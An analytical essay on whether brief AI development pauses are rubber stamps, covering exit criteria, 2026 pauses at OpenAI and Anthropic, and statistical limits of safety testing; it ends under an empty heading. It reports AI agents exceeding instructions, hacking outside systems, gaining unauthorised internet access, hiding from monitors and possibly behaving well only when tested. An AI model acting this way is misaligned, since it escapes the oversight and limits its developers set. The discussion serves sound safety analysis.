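# Are brief AI pauses rubber stamps? Exit criteria, the burden of proof, and what a short halt can achieve

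## What is a brief AI pause, and why do critics call it a rubber stamp?

An AI pause is a deliberate halt to some part of the work of building more capable AI systems. Proposals range from a single company holding back one training run to every country stopping the training of large models for decades. A brief pause is at the smaller end of this range. It halts a named part of frontier AI work (work on the most capable models of the day) for weeks or months, while other work may continue. Critics call such pauses rubber stamps. A review is a rubber stamp if its outcome doesn't depend on what the reviewers find, and critics claim that the paused work would be about as likely to restart after a worrying finding as after a reassuring one.

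The dispute goes back to March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). In the open letter, which has since collected 31,810 signatures, the institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols good enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", which is the standard of proof in a criminal court. Nine days later, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff conceded that the governance work they had listed would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". They hoped that a pause would at least get the companies talking to each other and build political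 will.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, replied to the letter within days in a *Time* article titled *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He thought a six-month pause was better than nothing, but he didn't sign because the letter asked for too little. He estimated that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years, and he wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs.

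The six months ended in September 2023 with AI companies still racing, and in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) the signatories had moved on to other requests. By then, few people defended a plain six-month pause, even among those who feared AI. *Pause For Thought* (2023), Scott Alexander's account of a debate on pausing, reports that everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, but the organisers couldn't find one participant to argue for the letter's actual request. The main complaint was that the pause would leave everybody roughly where they had started, or somewhat worse off, because chips would keep improving in the meantime, so progress might arrive in one jump, and the more careful companies would lose ground to the less careful ones.

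Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in its June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* that the world should have the option of a temporary pause. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Developers were now halting named parts of their own work for weeks at a time, and outsiders had to decide how much they could infer from a restart.

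### What a pause can stop

A frontier model passes through roughly four stages, and a pause can fall on any of them.

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns basic abilities from a very large body of data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes it as the most expensive and time-consuming stage, which makes it the natural target for anyone who wants to slow the development of bigger models. But companies can still prepare for a pretraining run while they are banned from starting one. According to *Pause For Thought*, most people in 2023 expected the companies to need more than six months of preliminary work before their next big run anyway, in which case a six-month ban would not have stopped any big runs.

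In reinforcement learning (RL), the next stage, developers give the model tasks and reward it for success. Halting RL leaves the pretrained model as it is, without the skills that further RL would have added.

Then the company's own staff start using the model, which can help build its successor before customers have seen it. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026. Some proposals address this internal use with a waiting period, a fixed delay between training a new model and using it to develop more capable ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period in November 2026, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

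Release, when outsiders get access, comes last. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse of the new model but does little about dangers inside the company, such as theft of the model or its behaviour while employees use it.

So "pause" in a headline can describe quite different events. The 2023 letter covered only training, and the Future of Life Institute specified that it did not mean stopping all AI research or withdrawing products already on the market. During its delay, Anthropic likewise kept selling its current models, as Rojas noted, and continued smaller-scale research, as UA.News reported.

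The stage also determines what anyone could learn during the halt, and I think participants in this debate tend to skip over that.

Researchers can test a finished model before its release, but before pretraining the model doesn't exist yet, so they can only test its predecessors or improve the security and training methods it will depend on.

Companies don't always accept the word "pause." In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the delay, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and prefers the term "pacing," meaning deliberately slowing the advance in capabilities. StanislavKrym (2026) did call the delay a pause, posting the relevant passage to the forum LessWrong within the day under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. A delay of six weeks or more to one named training run is a brief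 pause in the sense used above.

### Ending on a date and ending on a condition

A time-limited pause ends on a set date unless somebody extends it, while a condition-limited pause continues until somebody shows that a stated condition holds. The two may well end the same way if the tests come back clearly good or clearly bad. If the tests are inconclusive, work resumes on the set date under a time-limited pause but stays stopped under a condition-limited one.

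The 2023 letter awkwardly combines a minimum length, "at least 6 months", with safety protocols that look like a goal for that time. The Future of Life Institute didn't say whether labs could restart in month seven with the protocols unfinished. Its 2025 statement on superintelligence is much clearer. It gives no date and calls for a prohibition "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, along with strong public buy-in.

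The conditions for ending a pause don't have to concern a model's safety. *Pause For Thought* describes a proposal by the policy researcher David Manheim to pause only until governments have set up a regulator for frontier models. It also describes a "surgical" pause, in which the leading developers would stop just before AI becomes dangerous and use up their lead on safety research. In Alexander's example, if China were two years behind, the right length would be 1.9999 years. That pause would end when the rival had nearly caught up, even if the researchers had learned nothing.

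Anthropic's delay lasts at least six weeks, and the company has promised to extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January, UNN reported. How much that condition constrains anyone depends on who judges whether it has been met. *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a post on the newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that Anthropic is the judge: "The pause lasts until Anthropic is satisfied, and Anthropic decides what satisfied means."

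Ending a pause on a condition is not necessarily better than ending it on a date. If no evidence could ever meet the condition, the pause continues regardless of what anyone finds, just as a pause with a fixed end date ends regardless of what anyone finds. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, worried that a pause might never end. He pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent, including the ban on above-ground nuclear tests and various bans on genetic engineering.

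### The argument in four steps

Critics rarely set out the whole charge. Most of them press one or two parts of it. Assembled, it runs like this:

1. The pause lasts weeks or months, which is short compared with the problem.
2. The tests available in that time can't separate a safe model from an unsafe one.
3. Nobody has specified anything that would keep the pause in force, so the work resumes.
4. Observers take the resumption to mean that somebody checked the model and cleared it.

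Whether six weeks is short depends on what it is compared with. Amodei, in the passage that StanislavKrym posted, calls it "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a reasonable measure of how far the delay sets Anthropic back against its competitors, but not of how long the safety work takes. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the forecasting group AI Futures Project argues that getting the risk very low would take "many years of slowdown", and doubts that researchers are a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence.

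Jungpil Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, makes the complaint about missing conditions most fully in *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, a commentary of June 2026. Anthropic wrote in its own June report that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but Hahn objects that it answers none of the three. He asks what alignment research would have to achieve before work could resume, how well researchers would have to understand the inside of a model, which institutions would have to exist, and who would verify that they did. He concludes that a pause without exit criteria is "merely a deferral". He also touches on the weakness of the tests, calling the tools for looking inside models immature.

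Hahn is a little unfair to Anthropic. He writes that it called for a worldwide pause, but Anthropic wrote that it would be good to have the option of one, and that it would expect to take part if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. Since it hadn't proposed a pause, it is understandable that it gave no exit criteria. Still, the three requirements are Anthropic's own, and it is reasonable to apply them to any pause, including the one it began five months later. Anthropic had also conceded in June that a pause by one lab alone "accomplishes much less" than a coordinated one, because it changes which lab leads without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

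An older and more suspicious version of the charge applies to evaluation-based safety policies in general. Under such a policy, a developer promises to stop if tests show that its models have become too dangerous. Critics argue that developers accept these promises because they don't have to stop now and expect to be able to keep arguing that stopping isn't yet justified. In this account, if tests do reveal danger, developers will look for the smallest fix that lets training resume, and they will say that a more reckless competitor would otherwise take the lead. Few of them imagine concluding that the whole approach to building AI is too shaky and that large training runs should stop until the science has caught up, yet their promises reassure everyone else.

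This is a conjecture about motives, and it's hard to test from outside. It predicts short halts, modest fixes and quick restarts, but a developer that properly fixed a real but modest problem would produce the same record. Telling the two apart would require knowing what the developer would have done if the fix had failed.

### Three claims that can come apart

The four steps contain three separate claims. The claim about evidence is that a brief pause can't produce good enough grounds for calling a model safe. The claim about procedure is that work resumes regardless of the evidence. The claim about assurance is that people are more reassured by the resumption than they should be.

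Strictly speaking, only the claim about procedure makes a pause a rubber stamp, and it doesn't follow from the claim about evidence. If the tests are hopeless and work must stay stopped until someone proves it safe, the pause never ends. Work resumes after hopeless tests only if the rule, or the habit, is to restart unless someone proves danger. A developer could also have excellent tests, get an alarming result and carry on regardless.

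In 2023 the Future of Life Institute cited a precedent from the 1970s, when scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms) because of possible hazards. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, they prohibited some experiments and designed safety rules for others. Although the hazards were still largely conjectural, the scientists decided whether an experiment could go ahead based on its type, rather than rubber-stamping them all.

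The claim about assurance holds only if people are willing to be reassured by AI companies, and it isn't obvious that they are. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that few people really trust the industry, or the safety advocates who come from inside it. If so, a company might restart without any real test and still mislead hardly anyone. The claim can also hold where the other two fail. For example, a careful review might clear a model for one use, and the public might think it was cleared for every use.

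### Critics who want opposite things

Some of the people who dismiss brief pauses want much longer ones, as Yudkowsky did in 2023. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating a slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. That premise matters a lot because a few weeks of extra care look adequate only if the remaining problems are the kind that care can fix.

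Other critics think the pauses are publicity. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Amodei's essay appeared eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and that the company kept launching products throughout the autumn. The Tribune's September op-ed *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* suggests that his earlier call to slow down may have been an attempt to head off government regulation. Hahn raised a similar doubt in June, just after Anthropic filed for its stock market listing, though he added that this wasn't necessarily disqualifying.

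The Internet Governance Project, a policy research group, objects to any pause. IGP (2026) argues that rival governments would never trust each other enough to stop, and that an effective global pause would require systematic surveillance of computing worldwide. Better exit criteria wouldn't win the group over, and it would presumably object even more to a longer pause.

The publicity charge is the easiest of these to address. A company can use a delay well even if its motives are bad, so its motives don't settle much. *Same Song, New Ticker* adds that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day when pretraining starts. An outside assessor with access to the company's plans could fix that, but could not resolve Lifland's objection, which would stand even if every date were public.

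## How did the AI pauses of 2026 end, and who decided?

OpenAI ended four pauses during 2026 and restarted the work each time, although some parts stayed stopped. Anthropic paused part of its training over the summer, and its delay to pretraining was still running on 4 December. In each case, the company that stopped the work also decided when to restart it, and neither has reported that a regulator or outside assessor had to agree.

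Critics can fairly say that a rubber stamp would look like this, though successful repairs would leave much the same record. We might be able to tell which happened from what each company said it needed before restarting, and whether anything it found during the pause changed what it did.

### A pause that the public heard about afterwards

OpenAI disclosed the first of these pauses several weeks after it had ended. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which the company published on 20 July 2026, describes an internal model that OpenAI had trained to work alone for very long stretches. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, but during limited internal use it also did things that nobody had authorised. In one case, staff told it to post some results only on the company's internal chat, but it instead followed the benchmark's instructions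 to publish results on a public code-sharing site. Earlier models had given up when they hit a restriction, whereas this one often kept trying. OpenAI's existing tests hadn't caught the behaviour, so the company withdrew the model from internal use.

During the halt, OpenAI's staff turned the failures they had seen into new tests. They found that their models got worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, and trained this model to remember them better. They also built a monitor that follows a whole session, rather than one action at a time, and can stop it. They then retested the model in a small set of the situations where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access.

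The replay was probably more than a formality, since a company that had already made up its mind wouldn't have needed it. Still, OpenAI designed, ran and marked the test itself, and it published neither a pass mark nor the number of actions caught. It acknowledged that, because of randomness, a replay wouldn't always reproduce the original misbehaviour. The marking also looks generous in places. OpenAI rated one miss "low-severity", but an outside assessor might well have called it a near miss, because the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to stop, and only a timeout prevented harm.

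### The summer restrictions

On the day it published that account, OpenAI was shutting down part of its training infrastructure after discovering that its AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools) had compromised its research systems. During a cybersecurity evaluation, agents had also broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI conceded in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that its monitoring had concentrated on internal use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, and hadn't covered every run in which a model could use tools. The first pause had produced better safeguards for the kind of work in which OpenAI had found the problem, but the next failure occurred outside that work.

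OpenAI then imposed several separate restrictions. It first stopped its frontier models from running code, or using tools that could reach the internet, on its research computers. It fairly quickly opened a more restricted way to run code, and staff then reviewed the stopped work item by item. Some items resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes. The company also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned RL run for longer.

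On 7 August OpenAI also required work on Astra, its next flagship model, to move into more secure environments. It had preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on which safeguards a model's capabilities require. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 18 August OpenAI wrote that a significant number of jobs would stay paused until staff had moved them to the more secure environments.

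Under one of the new rules, if OpenAI's monitoring flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't do so conclusively, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The default for a single run is therefore to stop when the evidence is unclear, but OpenAI hasn't published a comparable default for the larger decision to end a pause.

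Plenty of work continued. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's September account of how AI is speeding up the company's own research, gives figures for the week after the 7 August restrictions. The computing power that researchers gave to Astra-class models in the RL work under analysis fell by a further 59.2%. They gave 17.2% more to other models, which made up about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the total, and that the total dropped by only about 2%. OpenAI concluded that computing power under new controls "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses".

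The two-week pause in July and August was a more serious interruption. OpenAI reports that RL computing fell sharply while its teams rebuilt their working methods. Some Astra-class RL continued. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of it went to testing the new protections, and the rest was presumably work that had already resumed under stricter controls.

### What ended the hold on the largest run

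The hold on OpenAI's largest RL run is the one case from the summer where the stated condition for resuming can be compared with how the pause ended. On 18 August OpenAI wrote that it would first do smaller-scale training and tests to check its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". It restarted the run ten days later. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI said it had done so after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

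Engineers can confirm that a training environment is isolated from the internet, but it is much harder to decide how much evidence of alignment is enough before a large run. OpenAI reported alignment tests in which Astra did far better than its predecessor, so it may well have thought it had met both conditions. However, it never published how much evidence it required. The held run was also for future versions of Astra, whose behaviour nobody could test yet. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

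OpenAI worked with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of the July incident. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, California) and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, independently investigated the models' behaviour and published their report on 26 August, two days before the large run restarted. OpenAI could have taken their findings into account, but they were investigating a past incident, and OpenAI's post about the restart doesn't mention asking either group whether it should go ahead.

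The delay to Astra ended in a release. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI was pausing some portions of its work on the model but would eventually release it. This is probably the most awkward detail in the sequence for OpenAI, because it predicted the release more than three weeks before it finished the work that was supposed to justify it. In its defence, "eventually" left the date and the safeguards open. On 1 September OpenAI announced that it had itself judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release under the Preparedness Framework, and promised to publish more of the supporting tests at launch. It released the model two days later, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported.

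Even if OpenAI had decided in July to release Astra, what its testing found in August seems to have affected the terms of the release. OpenAI had by then concluded that Astra was at the Critical level, and it planned to give only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities at first.

### Eleven days in September

OpenAI's next pause began 23 days after it restarted the large run. On 20 September a model in training gained limited, unauthorized internet access, even though the requirements OpenAI announced in August included network isolation. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, OpenAI stopped that training run and then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. The pause did not cover less capable models.

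Reports disagree about when the incident happened. NDTV put it on 2 September, but The Tribune quotes an October post in which OpenAI wrote that it resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began. That puts the start on 20 September, which is also the date in OpenAI's incident report. NDTV's "2" is most likely a typo for "20". If OpenAI took a few days to extend the halt from one run to all the others, the wider pause was somewhat shorter than eleven days.

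This pause had the clearest exit criterion of the year. OpenAI wrote that it would last until the company had "both validated that the gap is resolved and performed additional red-teaming", which means attacking its own systems to find weaknesses. The condition was public during the pause and specific enough for someone with access to check. But read literally, the second half only required OpenAI to do the red-teaming, whatever the results.

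For its red-teaming, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents discovered previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it restarted. It also barred internet access for frontier training. OpenAI reported that it hadn't found a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit, and because it concerns containment, it is little evidence of whether the models would try to get out.

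The findings clearly changed what OpenAI repaired, but it is less clear whether any finding would have extended the pause into a third or fourth week. A company that had always planned to restart around the beginning of October, and to fix whatever turned up by then, could have published the same account.

OpenAI's stated decision not to resume training the affected model is harder to reconcile with that reading. The training process had already been penalising the behaviour correctly, so OpenAI could have argued for patching the environment and continuing the run. The more suspicious version of the charge implies that developers will look for the smallest fix that lets training continue, but OpenAI gave up the run.

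OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year, and that they hadn't verified the fixes OpenAI said it had made. The fixes may have worked, but the public had only OpenAI's word for them, and the year's most searching outside review did not serve as a check on the decision to restart.

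In late November, OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost", and complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other developers held themselves to similar standards. A pause that sets a company back is less likely to be an empty gesture. But OpenAI didn't quantify the setback there, and its August figures suggest that researchers can redirect a good deal of the computing power when a restriction covers only one class of model.

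### The release that didn't go ahead

On 28 September, with training still paused, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to the model it had released at the start of the month. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the halt among the year's incidents and attributes it to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

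OpenAI shelved a planned release after its internal tests went badly. This is the best single piece of evidence against the rubber-stamp charge, because it shouldn't have happened if the outcome of OpenAI's reviews never depended on their findings.

There are two reasons not to rely on it too heavily. First, OpenAI was deciding about a release, and the incentives differ from those for a training run. Customers will notice and complain if a model exceeds its instructions, and some may sue, but outsiders may never find out if a training run restarts too early. A company that is quite careful about releases could therefore still be careless about restarts. Second, shelving a release may only delay the model, with no set date, because the developer can keep the base model (the pretrained model underneath the finished product), train it further and release a later version.

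### Anthropic's summer pause and winter delay

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations, which its staff discovered by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. A month later the company reported that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, for several weeks. Some stayed paused. Like OpenAI's item-by-item review, this suggests that somebody was deciding case by case what could resume, rather than waiting for a set date. It's hard to infer much more without knowing what requirements an environment had to meet.

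Amodei wrote that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay he announced on 30 November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, contrasts this with OpenAI's September pause, which followed a breach. Anthropic postponed pretraining "primarily in order to give us time" to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment, as quoted in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

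Under Amodei's terms, the delay lasts at least six weeks, smaller-scale research continues, and Anthropic will take longer if its progress by January falls short. OpenAI's September pause was to continue until the company had done certain things, whereas Anthropic's seems to end in January unless the company extends it. This difference could matter less in practice, since a cautious Anthropic could treat any serious doubt as a reason to extend the delay.

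Anthropic has given more detail about the work it is doing than about how much of it would be enough. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, mainly from the RL, pretraining and inference teams, and was moving more than 100 others, some of them senior. It set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Before using significant algorithmic advances in training, it now assesses whether they are safe and how easily staff can monitor them.

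The staff transfers are perhaps the most persuasive item on that list, because it is awkward to rush into a pretraining run after moving some of the pretraining staff to other work. The 18,000 fixes are harder to interpret, because the total doesn't show how serious the issues were or how many remain. Mathur also reports that Anthropic raised the standards it requires before training its next generation of models, so there is presumably some internal standard for the January decision.

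Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with roughly an employee's access. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* notes that METR also reviewed internal data and interviewed staff for a study of how fast the company is developing its models. Under the published terms, however, Anthropic itself decides whether it is satisfied, and neither group has a stated role in that decision.

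Amodei announced the delay on the last day of November, when the original start date had already arrived or passed. If the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale earlier that month mentioned the delay, it would be an earlier record of the plan, in a document that can expose a company to legal liability. That would partly answer the complaint that nobody outside the company saw the original date. The Associated Press report carried by WPXI doesn't mention whether the prospectus disclosed the delay, so that question is still open.

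### The cases side by side

The developer made the decision in every row of this table.

| Case | Trigger | What stopped | Condition for going ahead | Outside check | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: long-horizon model (disclosed 20 July) | Unauthorised actions during internal use | Internal use of one model | None published in advance | None reported | Limited access restored after OpenAI's own retest |
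| OpenAI: two-week RL pause (July to August) | Hugging Face incident | RL on the latest models intended for release | Stronger security and monitoring, with no published threshold | METR and Redwood investigated the incident | Work restarted under stricter controls |
| OpenAI: hold on largest RL run | Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra | The largest planned run and some others | Checked safeguards and more evidence of alignment | The same investigation | Large run restarted 28 August; some smaller runs stayed on hold |
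| OpenAI: Astra delay (August) | Possible Critical cyber capability | Parts of development and release | Safeguards good enough under OpenAI's own framework | Some external red-teaming | Released 3 September, with limits on cyber use |
| Anthropic: RL environments (summer) | Unclear | Higher-risk environments | Unclear | Unclear | Some stayed paused |
| OpenAI: September pause | Unauthorised internet access on 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Gap closed and further red-teaming done | None reported for the restart | Restarted 1 October; affected run abandoned |
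| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' safety concerns | Planned release | None published | None reported | Shelved |
| Anthropic: pretraining delay | No incident | Pretraining of the next model | Company satisfied with its progress by January | Embedded evaluators, with no stated role in the decision | Unfinished on 4 December |

### How much four restarts can tell us

Excluding pauses on releases and Anthropic's partly lifted pause, four pauses of internal work have ended. All four were at OpenAI, and the work restarted each time. This is only weak evidence that the pauses were rubber stamps. If each pause independently had the same chance *p* of ending with the work abandoned, the probability of four restarts in a row would be (1 − *p*)⁴. Even if *p* were 50%, four restarts would happen about one time in sixteen. By the usual 5% standard, four restarts can't rule out any value of *p* below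 about 53%.

The real evidence is weaker than that because the pauses weren't independent. One company carried out all of them within a few months, and two came from the same incident.

A bigger problem is that the restart rate is the wrong measure. Pauses are rubber stamps if bad findings don't make a restart less likely, so testing that charge requires comparing pauses with bad findings to pauses with good ones. In all four pauses, OpenAI started with a bad finding, made repairs, and reported that the repairs were good enough. No pause reached the point where a final check went badly and the company had to choose between restarting and waiting. The closest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, where OpenAI chose to wait, but it is only one case and it concerns a release.

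The findings did make some difference. OpenAI abandoned one run, kept several smaller ones on hold, and released Astra with restrictions. Critics could still argue that a company's main work will restart within weeks whatever it finds, and that the findings determine only what it repairs and what minor work it gives up. Nothing that happened in 2026 contradicts this, and it would be a real worry if true.

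Nearly all of the record comes from the developers, who choose what to disclose and when. Google reported in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, and KTVU notes that the disclosure followed an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. A developer might also have had an alarming test result and carried on without telling anyone, or have quietly dropped a dangerous run. The first kind of omission seems more likely, since companies get credit for announcing that they held back and blame for announcing that they didn't. If so, the disclosed cases probably look better than the full set would. Some disclosures deserve more trust, such as OpenAI's figures showing that its researchers moved most of the restricted computing power to other models, because the company had little to gain from publishing them.

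Anthropic's delay will eventually add another case. If pretraining starts in January, the delay could have been either a rubber stamp or six weeks of successful work. An extension would be more informative, because it would be much harder to explain unless Anthropic was paying attention to its own results.

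## Can a few months of testing show that a model is safe?

Even if a developer tests a finished model every day of a pause and never sees it do anything dangerous, that result rules out less than most people would expect. How reassuring it is depends on how rare dangerous behaviour must be for the model to count as safe, and on whether the model behaves the same way outside the tests.

### What a clean record rules out

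Under the rule of three, a statistical shortcut, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n* after *n* independent trials without a failure. It comes from the same calculation as the 53% figure for OpenAI's four restarts, except that *p* is now the chance that a trial fails. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, and the approximation is good once *n* is above about 30.

If each day of testing counts as one trial, 90 days without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 3.3% a day, or about 12 failures a year. Six failure-free weeks, the minimum length of Anthropic's delay, are consistent with a rate of up to 7.1% a day, or about 26 failures a year. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but the tests can't show that. To lower the upper limit to 1% a year, a developer would need about 300 system-years without a failure, where a system-year is one copy of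 the system running for one year.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a system that has not failed is likely to keep working. The answer depends on what the observer believed beforehand. An observer who starts out knowing nothing, and sees the system run for a time *t*₀ without failing, should give it a *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) chance of surviving a further time *t*. After ninety days without a failure, that chance is 50% for another ninety days and about 20% for another year.

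Observers with good reasons to trust the system can be more confident, but most of their confidence comes from those reasons. In one of the paper's examples, an observer wants to believe that a system will typically run for a million hours before failing, but will test it for only a thousand. The observer essentially has to believe this before the test begins.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) is about software for systems such as aircraft and reactors, where reliability targets are extreme. Butler and Finelli calculated the testing time for a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed once.

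Few people ask an AI model to be that reliable, and testing is quite practical when the target is looser. Littlewood and Strigini mention British guidance for nuclear power, under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, 30,000 demands without a failure would support that figure, and an AI company could run that many very quickly.

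But one failure in 10,000 may be far too many for a model in heavy use. If staff and customers gave it a million tasks a day, it would fail a hundred times a day. That might be fine if the failures were wrong answers, but not if they were attempts to steal the model's weights.

This problem affects the largest alignment test of Astra that OpenAI has described. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model's testing and safeguards, describes a simulation built from 54,218 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. For each task, OpenAI kept the earlier conversation, had Astra produce a new final turn, and used another model to imitate the responses of any software tools. A monitor then rated misbehaviour from 0 to 4, with 4 reserved for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan. No task reached level 4. By the rule of three, the upper bound on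 the rate of level 4 events is about one in 18,000 tasks, which would still allow about 55 a day at a million tasks a day. Even this bound holds only if the monitor would have noticed such an event.

### Why running many copies helps less than it seems

A developer could collect 300 system-years in little more than a day by running 100,000 copies of a model. Butler and Finelli likewise calculated that extra copies shorten a test in proportion, although even 10,000 copies of their flight software would have needed 114 years. But the rule of three applies only to independent trials, and runs of a single model can depend on each other in several ways.

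Developers often write a limited number of test scenarios and run each one many times. If the model tends to behave the same way in every run of a scenario, the extra runs add little information. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this clustering. When *m* runs share each scenario and the results within a scenario have a correlation of *ρ*, *n* runs are equivalent to about *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. If a developer runs 100 scenarios 100 times each and the correlation is 0.5, the 10,000 runs are equivalent to about 198 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.5% rather than 0.03%.

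Even programs written by different people tend to fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, but their failures coincided much more often than chance would explain. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. Copies of one AI model share all their weights, so they should fail on the same inputs even more often.

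Some failures also take a long time to appear. OpenAI's long-horizon model, for example, got worse at remembering its instructions as sessions went on. Running a thousand copies for an hour each can't show what happens in the thousandth hour of a single session.

Other failures occur only when several copies of a model interact. OpenAI reports that Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, speculated about whether other agents were present and about contacting them in 43% of a sample of runs on difficult hacking problems. Astra considered something similar in under 4%. But OpenAI's published measurements don't cover contact between agents working for the same user, even though the company had already noticed such contact in internal testing.

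The most serious dependence between test results would arise if a model behaved well whenever it thought it was being tested. Every copy would then pass for the same reason, so a million passes would provide no more evidence of safety than one.

### Repairs and new models

A clean test record strictly applies only to the version tested. Developers use pauses to fix flaws, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault. They think the only way to become confident that it hasn't is to run the software for a long time afterwards. OpenAI found and fixed new flaws during its eleven-day pause in September, so any period of clean testing before the restart must have been shorter than eleven days.

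Repairs also bring diminishing returns, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. The comparison with AI is rough, since nobody can list the faults in a neural network and remove them one at a time. Retraining can also change many behaviours at once, so a repaired model is probably harder to vouch for than a repaired program.

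Before pretraining, a developer has to argue from its record with earlier models. Littlewood and Strigini have a formula for this too. If a method has worked in all *n* past uses, an observer who started with no knowledge of the method should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Five safe models in a row would give about 86% for the sixth. This is probably generous, since it assumes that the sixth model resembles the other five, and developers build new models to get new abilities.

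### How much a passed test should change anyone's mind

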